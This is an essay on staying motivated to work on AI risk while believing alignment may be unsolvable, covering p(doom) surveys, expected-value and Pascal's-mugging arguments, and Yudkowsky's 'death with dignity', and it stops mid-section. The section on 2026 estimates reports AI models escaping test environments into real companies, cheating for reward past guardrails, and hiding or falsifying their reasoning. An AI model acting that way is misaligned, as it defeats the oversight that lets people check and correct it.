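# Working on AI risk while believing it may be unsolvable: motivation, grief and the case for acting anyway

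## What "unsolvable" means here, and who believes it

AI alignment means getting an artificial intelligence system to do what its makers or users intend. Companies already do a lot of this, with mixed success, when they train chatbots to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Alignment is harder when a system is more capable than the people supervising it, because a supervisor who cannot follow its reasoning, or tell a sound plan from a harmful one, cannot correct it in the usual way. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) more loosely, for a system that roughly matches or beats people across most intellectual work.

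An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers think a misaligned superintelligence would pose one, because it would pursue goals nobody chose and people would be unable to stop it. The shorthand p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Two people can quote 10% and 30% without disagreeing, because they may be estimating different things. People differ on whether to count only extinction or also a future in which humans survive but have no say in anything, and on whether the estimate covers this decade or has no end date.

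Some people who work to prevent such a catastrophe think they will probably fail, and a few call the problem unsolvable. They use "unsolvable" to mean at least three different things.

### Three beliefs behind one word

The strongest belief is that alignment is impossible in principle, so nobody could keep a superintelligence under control however long they worked at it. Its best-known proponent is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, reconstructs his case roughly as follows. An advanced system keeps learning, eventually rewrites its own code, and meets people who want to misuse it. Keeping it safe permanently would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, then keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Nobody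 has managed that with any complex program. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it, and a program that changes itself can store part of its code somewhere the proof does not cover. Software firms can usually patch a failure afterwards, but not one that causes extinction. Yampolskiy concludes that permanent safety is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

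If the premises hold, nobody can guarantee safety forever. Concluding that catastrophe is nearly certain requires a further assumption about how the risk changes over time. Suppose people had a 1% chance each year of losing control of a superintelligence. If that rate never fell, their chance of keeping control for a century would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, and over longer periods it would approach zero. If the rate instead halved every ten years, their chance of never losing control would level off at about 82%. Safety isn't guaranteed in either case, but the odds are very different. Yampolskiy has a reason to reject the second scenario, since he expects the systems to keep changing themselves, but he is forecasting this rather than proving it.

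Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a prominent sceptic about AI doom, makes the opposite forecast. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction of his view, he expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures following each new threat. A personal AI assistant might screen out manipulative messages as a spam filter does. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

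Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are almost as pessimistic as Yampolskiy, though they claim less. They think alignment is solvable, but not in the time available. MIRI, a nonprofit, has since changed its strategy in light of their views. Yudkowsky, whose 2022 post on "death with dignity" made this outlook famous, wrote the same year that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence within months. The pair's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore warns about superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding.

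Much of the disagreement over this belief is about how many attempts people get. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Yudkowsky fears there will be too little time to learn from mistakes before AGI. The article also quotes Jan Leike, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, who argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine, because new models cost so much and improve so smoothly that no single one will give anybody a sudden overwhelming advantage.

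Leike acknowledged that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because no model was really superhuman yet. A commenter in the online discussion *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy. Now what?* makes the same point, placing most of the risk in the superintelligences that would follow a few years after the first economy-changing systems. Lessons from repeated small failures are very useful if those later systems resemble the earlier ones, but it is hard to know in advance whether they will. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) raises a milder worry about time, saying that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but the improvement has not been enough to match the higher stakes.

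Others think alignment can be solved but expect that it won't be. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, said in December 2025 that safe, aligned AI is possible but will not arrive without regulation. Transformer reported that he thinks companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) puts the chance of extinction at 25% or more on the current trajectory. He argues that unless humanity starts to take the problem far more seriously, any solution will come through luck.

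Even if a solution to AI risk were available, competition might stop people from using it. Marks, a researcher whom Fortune (2026) quoted in September, blamed commercial pressure and companies' fear of "less responsible" competitors. He only partly fits this view, because he also said that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them. One developer's restraint achieves little if its customer can switch to another, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) includes an example. After a dispute with Anthropic over safety limits, the US Defense Department cut its use of the company's Claude models and labelled the firm a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

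These beliefs call for different work. Anyone persuaded by Yampolskiy has little reason to do alignment research, except perhaps to establish its limits, and a strong reason to argue that nobody should ever build a superintelligence. Someone who thinks the problem is lack of time will want more research and a delay that can end when the research succeeds. Someone who shares Russell's view will value a rule that binds every developer at once more than another technique.

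Different news would also change each belief. If someone published a method that reliably aligned a superhuman system, Yampolskiy would have to find a flaw in it or give up his argument. Yudkowsky would have at least part of his textbook, and Russell would still want to know who would make the companies use the method.

### What a p(doom) leaves out

You can't tell any of this from a single probability. Two researchers can both put their p(doom) at 80% even if only one of them has reason to believe that more work would help. The first might think that in 80 of every 100 ways the future could go, humanity is lost whatever anyone does, and in the other 20 it is safe whatever anyone does. The second might think that 50 are hopeless, 10 are safe, and 40 depend on how much good work people do. If she expects 30 of those 40 to go badly at the present level of effort, her total is also 80.

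A person's marginal contribution is how much their work raises the probability of a good outcome, and p(doom) doesn't measure it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that risk seems to him "very elastic to how much people try". Transformer reports that he thinks political will for international coordination, with heavy investment in safety, could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%.

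A low estimate of the risk doesn't settle whether to keep working on it any more than a high one does. Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Someone who believes that has as little reason to continue such research as someone who believes it is hopeless.

### How common the pessimism is

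*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The survey received 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

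That measures concern, which is much weaker than pessimism. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated", so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. None of the nine statements is about the probability of a catastrophe or whether anyone can solve alignment. Many respondents had not reached the question of whether alignment is solvable, since 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about and 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly.

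The safety researchers in the sample answered very differently. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But they made up only 9.3% of the sample, and most came through a single Cambridge fellowship, which also funded Field's research. All nine averages Field gives for them are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that he was averaging seven people's answers. The gap suggests that safety researchers are more worried about catastrophic risks than the other two groups, but it is no basis for estimating what share of them expects to fail.

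Field also found that the least worried respondents tended to know the least about alignment research, and he suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. It may, but the correlations are modest (−0.23 for one central concept), and the influence could run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

Older evidence is mostly of historical interest, since opinion has changed as the technology has developed. In an earlier and much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Field cites, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the scenario in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Nobody he approached at MIRI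 was available, so his sample lacked the organisation most associated with the belief that time will run out.

Individual estimates at least show how widely people disagree. Field cites Yampolskiy's figure of 99% for an existential catastrophe and LeCun's of effectively zero. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly". In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", Semafor reported. These are answers to different questions, so averaging them would be misleading. Figures near Yampolskiy's are rare even among people who work on AI risk. Most of those who think failure is a serious possibility think success is too.

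### Estimates that moved in 2026

David Dalrymple, who knew the pessimists' arguments well, was running an AI safety programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency when he cut his estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Transformer noted that he did so "even assuming no further progress is made on alignment".

Dalrymple explained his reasoning to an interviewer who writes as Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. AlphaGo's victory over a human Go champion had once persuaded him that an AI could develop dangerous strategic ability without wisdom. But developers train language models on an enormous body of human writing before training them towards particular goals, and Dalrymple thinks this early training already gives the models a fairly good grasp of what being good means.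 He therefore describes current models as "in the right basin". They are still flawed, but he expects them to improve themselves towards good values, as water anywhere in a basin runs down to the same low point. He still called the remaining 5–8% unacceptable.

By July Dalrymple had left the agency and his p(doom) was below 5%. The show notes to Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview, *Alignment with Awakening*, divide the remaining risk into five dangers. Only one is that he has misjudged the models. The others are a catastrophic misuse of biology, a military first strike with an unproven weapon, a clash between two violent coalitions, and competition for land between solar farms and food. He is more pessimistic than Russell about politics. He told Vals that he had favoured international governance in 2023 but no longer saw much hope in it, because the spread of powerful AI now looked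 unavoidable. That belief would raise the p(doom) of someone who thought the models untrustworthy, but Dalrymple concludes that good systems must become numerous enough to contain the bad ones.

Much of Dalrymple's evidence for his change of mind seems to come from long conversations with the models. Ivan Vendrov wrote on the forum LessWrong that either the models had fooled an unusually well-informed person into thinking them safe, or Dalrymple was right and technical alignment is "basically solved". Vals objected that users of the model Dalrymple admired often report it lying. Dalrymple admits that his evidence is hard to share, and in the podcast he described it as so empirical "that I can't even transfer the evidence". Other people can assess his argument about training on human text for themselves, but they have to take the rest on trust.

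Later events fit his view less well. In September Marks pointed to models from several developers that had hacked out of test environments and into real companies without being asked to. Semafor reported that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month, writing that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher still at the company, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

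In November the worry shifted from future systems to existing ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources described two technical problems. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and as models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety guardrails. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or produce a misleading version of it.

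"Many" is imprecise, and people alarmed enough to speak to a reporter are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. Doubting whether a particular model should be released is also different from having a p(doom). Still, these people know systems that outsiders cannot examine, and they disagree in familiar ways. Some think the problem is fixable, which makes it a question of time. Others are unconvinced and want the companies to stop training new models altogether, which someone could support whether they think control is impossible or just too far off. Some told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety, so they doubt that a solution would be used even if researchers found one.

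OpenAI's spokesperson responded by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company may slow down or hold back even when doing so has downsides, but cautioned those who see withholding the strongest models as the solution that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

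## The expected-value argument for trying at low odds

People who expect to fail often defend their work by its expected value. To calculate this, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, for example, has the same expected value as saving ten lives for certain. Applied to AI risk, the argument has four premises:

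1. An existential catastrophe would be an enormous loss.
2. Extra effort would make one slightly less likely.
3. Even a slight reduction in the chance of so great a loss is worth more than anything else the same person could do.
4. People should do whatever has the highest expected value.

If all four are true, people should work to prevent the catastrophe even when they will probably fail.

The size of the loss is the easiest premise to defend, at least if the catastrophe is extinction. For its low estimate, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a rough calculation posted on LessWrong, assumes that the 8.3 billion people now alive have 40 years left on average, so they would lose 332 billion years of life if extinction were immediate. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) adds future generations, allows for the chance that something else kills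 them first, and arrives at a loss equivalent to 90 billion people. Counting everyone who might ever live gives far larger numbers, which attract most of the philosophical objections, but the argument doesn't need them. The size of the loss is less certain if the catastrophe is a future in which humans survive but have no say in anything, because people disagree about how bad that would be.

### What the same push buys at different odds

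How much an effort raises the chance of success depends partly on how high that chance already is. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1 and a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. A research programme that doubles the odds would raise a 50% chance to about 67%, but a 1% chance to only about 2%.

| Chance of success before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
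|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |

The programme adds about 17 times less to the chance of success when that chance starts at 1% than when it starts at 50%, and 167 times less when it starts at 0.1%. The chance of success plotted against the logarithm of the odds is an S-shaped logistic curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Exams with a pass mark work similarly. An extra hour of revision makes little difference to a student who is almost sure to fail or almost sure to pass, and matters most to one close to the mark.

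Efforts to improve the odds add up on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the odds is one bit, the unit in which Yudkowsky counts his "dignity points". Seven doublings raise a 1% chance to 56%. The first adds about one percentage point and the seventh adds 17. A researcher's own doubling would therefore add 17 percentage points if six other groups supplied the rest. But if she is confident that they will, her estimate should already have included their work and been 39% instead of 1%.

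The curve also assumes that a given effort multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start, which isn't always true. Suppose success requires both a reliable alignment method and a rule that makes companies use it, and each independently has a 10% chance of happening, so the chance of getting both is 1%. Research that doubles the chance of finding the method raises the chance of success by one percentage point, to 2%. If the rule were already in force, the same research would raise it by ten points, from 10% to 20%. Technical and political work can therefore make each other more valuable, and someone who has little hope for one should also expect less from work on the other.

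### One person's share

Suppose 5,000 people work on AI risk, and between them they double the odds of success from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99. They raise the chance of survival by 0.98 percentage points, and an equal share of that is about 2 in a million for each of them. With 8 billion lives at stake, the share is worth

(2/101 − 1/100) ÷ 5,000 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 15,700 lives.

Nobody would ever see those lives. Almost certainly, this person's career would make no difference to whether humanity survives.

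The same person could instead take a well-paid job and donate $50,000 a year for ten years. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that its recommended charities save a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (nets against malarial mosquitoes). The donations would save 91 to 143 lives, so the person's share in preventing a catastrophe is 110 to 170 times larger. That share falls to about 1,600 lives if the field doubles a 0.1% chance and about 160 if it doubles a 0.01% chance. Donating becomes the better choice once the starting chance falls below a threshold between 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 18,000, depending on the charity. A very pessimistic person can therefore still accept the argument, but someone who says the odds are "basically zero" has to decide whether they are below that threshold.

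An equal share of the field's gain overstates what one more researcher adds. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objects that 500 researchers would have much more than half as good a chance of averting disaster as 1,000 would. If the field's gain grew with the square root of its size, one more person would add half the average, or about 7,800 lives. The employer might also have hired someone nearly as good instead. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* assumes that only 30% of a new researcher's contribution would not have happened otherwise, and describes that figure as a judgment call. That leaves about 2,400 lives, still at least 16 times what the donor saves.

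Pessimism about AI also reduces the value of the donations. If a donor saves a two-year-old who then dies in a catastrophe two years later, the child has gained two years of life instead of 58. Anyone who is 99% sure of extinction in ten years should value a mosquito net at less than a fifth of the usual amount.

There are alternatives besides GiveWell's charities, however. Commenters on the same calculation pointed out that a donor could fund AI safety instead, and that a fairer test would compare work on AI risk with efforts against other existential risks, such as pandemics. Work on AI risk could do more good than malaria nets and still not be the best thing a person could work on.

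A bigger weakness is that nobody has measured how much the whole field reduces the risk. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* shows how much the result depends on this number. Its low estimate assumes 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1% over 20 years, which works out to about one life saved per year of work. Its central estimate assumes 2,500 researchers have an even chance of cutting the risk by 5% in five years, which works out to one life per five minutes of work, about 25,000 times as many. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* includes a model in which an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. In that model, one more career averts 49 millionths of the risk, roughly 25 times the share in the example above. The 5,000 workers assumed in that example are also a guess, and probably too many, since *AI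 Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them technical.

Estimates like these can contain large errors that go unnoticed. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* concluded that a new researcher does as much good as someone who gives GiveWell about $5 million a year. In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, pointed out that the group had put the risk of AI catastrophe at 25%, not the 0.75% attributed to it. The student who wrote the paper could not say where the lower figure had come from, and now endorses the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Correcting the error makes the work look more valuable, but finding one input wrong by a factor of 33 is a reason to doubt the others.

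Still, the argument needs only a small effect. With 5,000 workers and 8 billion lives at stake, raising the chance of survival by less than 0.01 percentage points would be enough for the field's average member to match the donor. I expect most people who accept that the danger is real to accept that the field can have an effect of that size.

### If alignment is impossible in principle

So far the example has assumed that technical work can succeed. If Yampolskiy is right, its chance of success is zero, and doubling that leaves it at zero. The expected-value argument would then support only work to stop anyone from building the system.

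If an AI system would eventually kill everyone, each year of delay would still give 8 billion people another year of life. A campaign with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning a one-year delay would be worth 800,000 years of life in expectation, as much as saving 20,000 people who each have 40 years left to live. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure diseases rather than kill people would count the same delay as a harm.

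Most people can't be certain which sense of "unsolvable" is correct, but they can estimate what their work would achieve under each one and average the results, weighted by how likely they think each sense is. The figures below are invented to show the method. The last two columns show how much one worker raises the chance of survival, in millionths.

| If alignment is... | Probability | Technical research | Work towards a binding limit |
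|---|---|---|---|
| impossible in principle | 30% | 0 | 1 |
| not solvable in the time available | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| solvable but not going to be done | 20% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.6 | 1.9 |

This person thinks lack of time is the most likely problem, and if she acted on that alone, she would choose technical research. But the binding limit has a higher average because it achieves something in every row. This result depends on her beliefs. If she moved 20 percentage points from "impossible" to "not in time", research would lead by 2.2 to 2.1.

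People can also allow for the chance that their pessimism is wrong. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a secular solstice gathering, Speyer separates the odds given by a person's best model from the odds that person should accept overall, given how much the model may have missed. Suppose a researcher's model puts success at 0.1%, but she sees a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is 30%. Doubling the odds would add 0.1 percentage points if the model is right and 16 if it is wrong, for an average of 1.7. About 95% of the expected value of her work comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. She can recognise this while still expecting to fail, so she doesn't have to assume that her plan will work.

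### Acting on tiny probabilities

A chance of 2 in a million may seem too small to build a career on. Philosophers call the extreme version of this worry Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance that he is honest seems to justify handing it over. An expected-value argument for doing so has gone wrong somewhere.

People in AI safety sometimes answer that their work can't be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom) is high. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* gives a counterexample. God will toss a coin to send everyone to heaven or to hell, and a stranger offers to rig the toss so everyone goes to heaven in exchange for your wallet. The 50% risk of hell gives you no reason to pay, because the chance that paying changes the outcome is minuscule. The author thinks one person's chance of averting catastrophe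 is high enough with AI, because most readers are at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. That is a reason to think influence is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often attempts at influence succeed.

How people treat small risks elsewhere offers better support. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, argues that acting on chances of one in a million or more is ordinary prudence. Pilots train for engine failures, which cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Astronomers search for asteroids big enough to destroy civilisation, although he puts the chance of a collision at 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century. In an election with more than 10 million voters, a single vote can have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive, yet few people think voting is a case of Pascal’s mugging.

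The share of 2 in a million just clears Lewis's threshold. For someone who puts the chance of success at 0.1%, the share is 0.2 in a million, which falls below it. But Lewis notes that the threshold depends on how the effort is divided. Checking for traffic before crossing a road once prevents very little harm, yet nobody concludes that people should stop looking. A commenter on the coin story similarly argues that if thousands of people each decline to work on AI risk because their own share is tiny, together they give up a change that none of them would call tiny. In the example, 5,000 refusals would lower humanity's chance of survival by almost one percentage point.

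None of this settles what to do about much smaller probabilities. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough prize makes a gamble better than a modest certain benefit, however small the chance of winning. His example is a choice between spending $2,000 to save one person from malaria and spending it on speculative physics that has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. He accepts that choosing the physics feels absurd, but thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

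Wilkinson also answers the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues that a person lives only once and takes too few gambles for the long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that this may be a good reason for caution with one's own life, but how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by countless people. If they all maximise expected value, some of the long shots should succeed. This reply applies better to research than to extinction, because humanity doesn't get many separate chances to survive.

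*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to reject fanaticism cleanly. A dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. She dies that night, after 50,000 trades have left her with a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

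To avoid this, a theory must either reject a slight extra risk at some point, however large the possible gain, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with each choice. Theories that reject the risk can make the right decision depend on events in remote parts of space and time that nobody can affect, while theories that always accept it rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any finite benefit.

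Someone who works on AI risk does not have to solve this paradox. A rule to ignore every chance below one in a billion would exclude the devil's later offers but not the 2 in a million chance. The rule would start to affect the case for working on AI risk if the odds were as bad as the most extreme rhetoric suggests. Speyer points out that if success were that improbable, appeals to a bright future would be as Pascalian as the mugger's promise.

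### A future that stays dangerous

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He concludes that pessimism about the risk makes that claim harder to defend.

In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. They raise the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which includes this century's value and the expected value of later ones. Multiplying the two gives f × v. The r cancels out because a higher risk gives people more to prevent but also lowers the expected value of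 the future they are protecting. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

More generous assumptions don't help the pessimist much. If value grows linearly from century to century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. Even cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20%.

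The usual reply is that the risk will fall after a dangerous period. Thorstad agrees that this would restore much of the value if the period is short and the world afterwards is very safe. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

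Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, greater wealth or settling other planets will make humanity safe soon enough. He deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, which matters most here. Many people who fear that time will run out expect only one dangerous period. If people align the first superintelligence, it could help them manage later threats. If the risk is 99% this century and 0.1% in each later one, raising the chance of surviving this century from 1% to 1.98% adds almost ten centuries to humanity's expected future. If the risk stayed at 99% in every century, the same increase would add about a hundredth of a century.

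Yampolskiy's view fits the constant-risk model better, because people would have to refrain from building a superintelligence in this and every later century, and a successful ban would protect them only while it lasted. The two kinds of pessimist could both put p(doom) at 99% and still differ a thousandfold on what survival is worth.

People can also be unsure whether the risk will fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. In this model, someone who is 90% sure that the long-run risk is 20% per century, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 0.01%, should value the future at about 1,000 centuries, compared with four if they were certain of the 20% figure. Nearly all of that value comes from the optimistic scenario,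 so the argument may not persuade anyone who dislikes letting unlikely possibilities dominate a decision.

The example of 5,000 workers holds whichever side is right, because it counts only people who are already alive. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be cost-effective enough to be justified by their benefits to living people. His model is a good reason not to multiply the 15,700 lives by trillions of descendants.

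### Effort that makes things worse

The premise that effort helps would also be false if the effort did harm. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* believes much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The same commenter worries that work on today's models may crowd out research that would matter more for superintelligence. Another commenter thinks the whole difficulty is making the effect positive at all, since even useless research takes up other people's attention.

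A project with a 90% chance of helping and a 10% chance of doing equal harm has 80% of the expected value of one that is sure to help. At 70% and 30% it has 40%, and at even odds it has none. One commenter cited a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, whose default settings give a small alignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it does have one, a 30% chance of doing harm.

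Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has an especially strong reason to avoid speeding it up. In the example, the 5,000 workers together raise the chance of survival by 0.98 percentage points for 8 billion people. If those people have 40 years left, the gain is about 3.1 billion years of life. Bringing a nearly certain extinction forward by one year would take away about 7.9 billion. If the field hastened extinction by five months, it would cancel its whole benefit to people alive today. A single worker would cancel their share of that benefit by hastening extinction by about 40 minutes.

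Low odds also make reckless projects look attractive. Consider a gamble that is equally likely to double or halve the odds of success. If the chance of success is 1%, doubling the odds adds 0.98 percentage points and halving them subtracts only 0.5, so the gamble is worth taking on average. If the chance is 90%, doubling adds 4.7 points and halving subtracts 8.2, so it is not. A person who wrongly believes that humanity is nearly doomed will therefore accept gambles that make everyone less safe, even if their arithmetic is correct.

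These are reasons to choose the work carefully rather than give up on all of it. The commenter who raised the problem of commercialisation advises people not to start a career in AI safety until they can explain how safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid repeating it. That is sensible advice, and it makes the argument more demanding, because each person needs a reason to think that their particular job does some good, not just that the field as a whole does.

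### The last 1%

An argument for working on AI risk at such low odds of success may also apply when the odds are very high. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he told people this, they replied that he surely wasn't more than 99% confident, and should keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. If people have to keep working whether there is a 1% chance of success or a 1% chance of failure, it is hard to see what anyone could learn that would let them stop.

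The arithmetic seems to support this. Doubling the odds when the chance of success is 99% raises that chance by half a percentage point, about half the gain at 1%. With the same 5,000 workers and 8 billion lives, the optimist's share is about 8,000 lives, far more than the donor's.

But the premise was that AI risk is worth more than anything else the person could do, and beating malaria nets doesn't establish that. The post argues that people should notice when their top priority has become "arguably 100x less important", and suggests other problems that would remain if alignment were solved: how society can use powerful AI responsibly, how to keep it secure, and how to avoid cruelty to AI systems if they can suffer. Suppose the researcher puts the chance that society handles one of these well at 80%. Doubling those odds, from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, would add nine percentage points, 18 times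 what he could gain by doubling the odds on alignment. If the stakes were even a tenth as large, he should switch.

By the expected-value argument, an optimist can therefore leave alignment research, and so can a pessimist who sees better odds in working for a delay, but only to do the next most valuable thing. One commenter on the post says that people need to look after their emotional health "so they can keep working on anything effectively", and on this argument alone they would have no other reason to rest.

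## How to set a goal when defeat is likely

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong saying that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He then turned to the problem of staying motivated if you agree. A researcher who thinks the chance of survival is close to zero could double it and it would still be close to zero. In expected value, the doubling may be worth a career, but it is hard to stay motivated by a change too small to notice.

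He proposed that people aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity", or at least with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one point however low they were. People can earn these points even if the world ends anyway.

One of his examples was research into the inner workings of AI models, which he thought might at best let an employee warn that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. He expected managers to go ahead anyway, because the warning would be uncertain and competitors would be close behind. He still thought humanity would die with more dignity if somebody had given that warning than if nobody had known how to. He felt the same about MIRI's work. It had failed, but without it people would have faced the end wondering whether a serious attempt might have been enough.

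Yudkowsky rejected the calm acceptance of death that "dying with dignity" normally suggests. He wrote that giving up the fight would not raise humanity's log odds of survival, and that he saw no dignity in pretending not to regret the death of his planet.

### Which parts were a joke

The post ends with an imaginary reader asking whether it was an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky replying "Why, of course!" This confused many readers. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, explained in a comment that only that answer and the title were jokes, and Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed his comment. The title presented "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Bensinger pointed out that neither a high p(doom) nor a way of motivating oneself is a strategy. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it didn't require its researchers to think in these terms.

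The staff also didn't all share Yudkowsky's pessimism. In a survey Bensinger ran a year earlier, five of them put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Those five may not be typical of the staff, but three of them gave humanity at least a 30% chance, while Yudkowsky loosely put it at "0%" in his post.

The idea was also older than the post. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* compiles quotations from conversations that MIRI began publishing in November 2021, in which Yudkowsky was already ranking failures by their dignity. In his ranking, developers who train a model on the tests meant to catch its misbehaviour fail with little dignity. Those who see it fail the tests and carry on have less, and those who never thought of testing it have even less.

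In the same conversations, he gave another reason for seeking dignity besides motivation. He saw no way to win through hard work alone, but he hoped for a "miracle", meaning a surprise showing that his understanding of the problem was wrong in some helpful way. He thought people could make better use of a miracle the more competently they were failing when it came.

### One comforting assumption leads to another

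Someone who expects every realistic plan to fail may be tempted to assume that their own plan will work, reasoning that if it can't, everyone is dead anyway, so they lose nothing by assuming it will. This can sound like an expected-value argument, since the plan only makes a difference in the worlds where it works.

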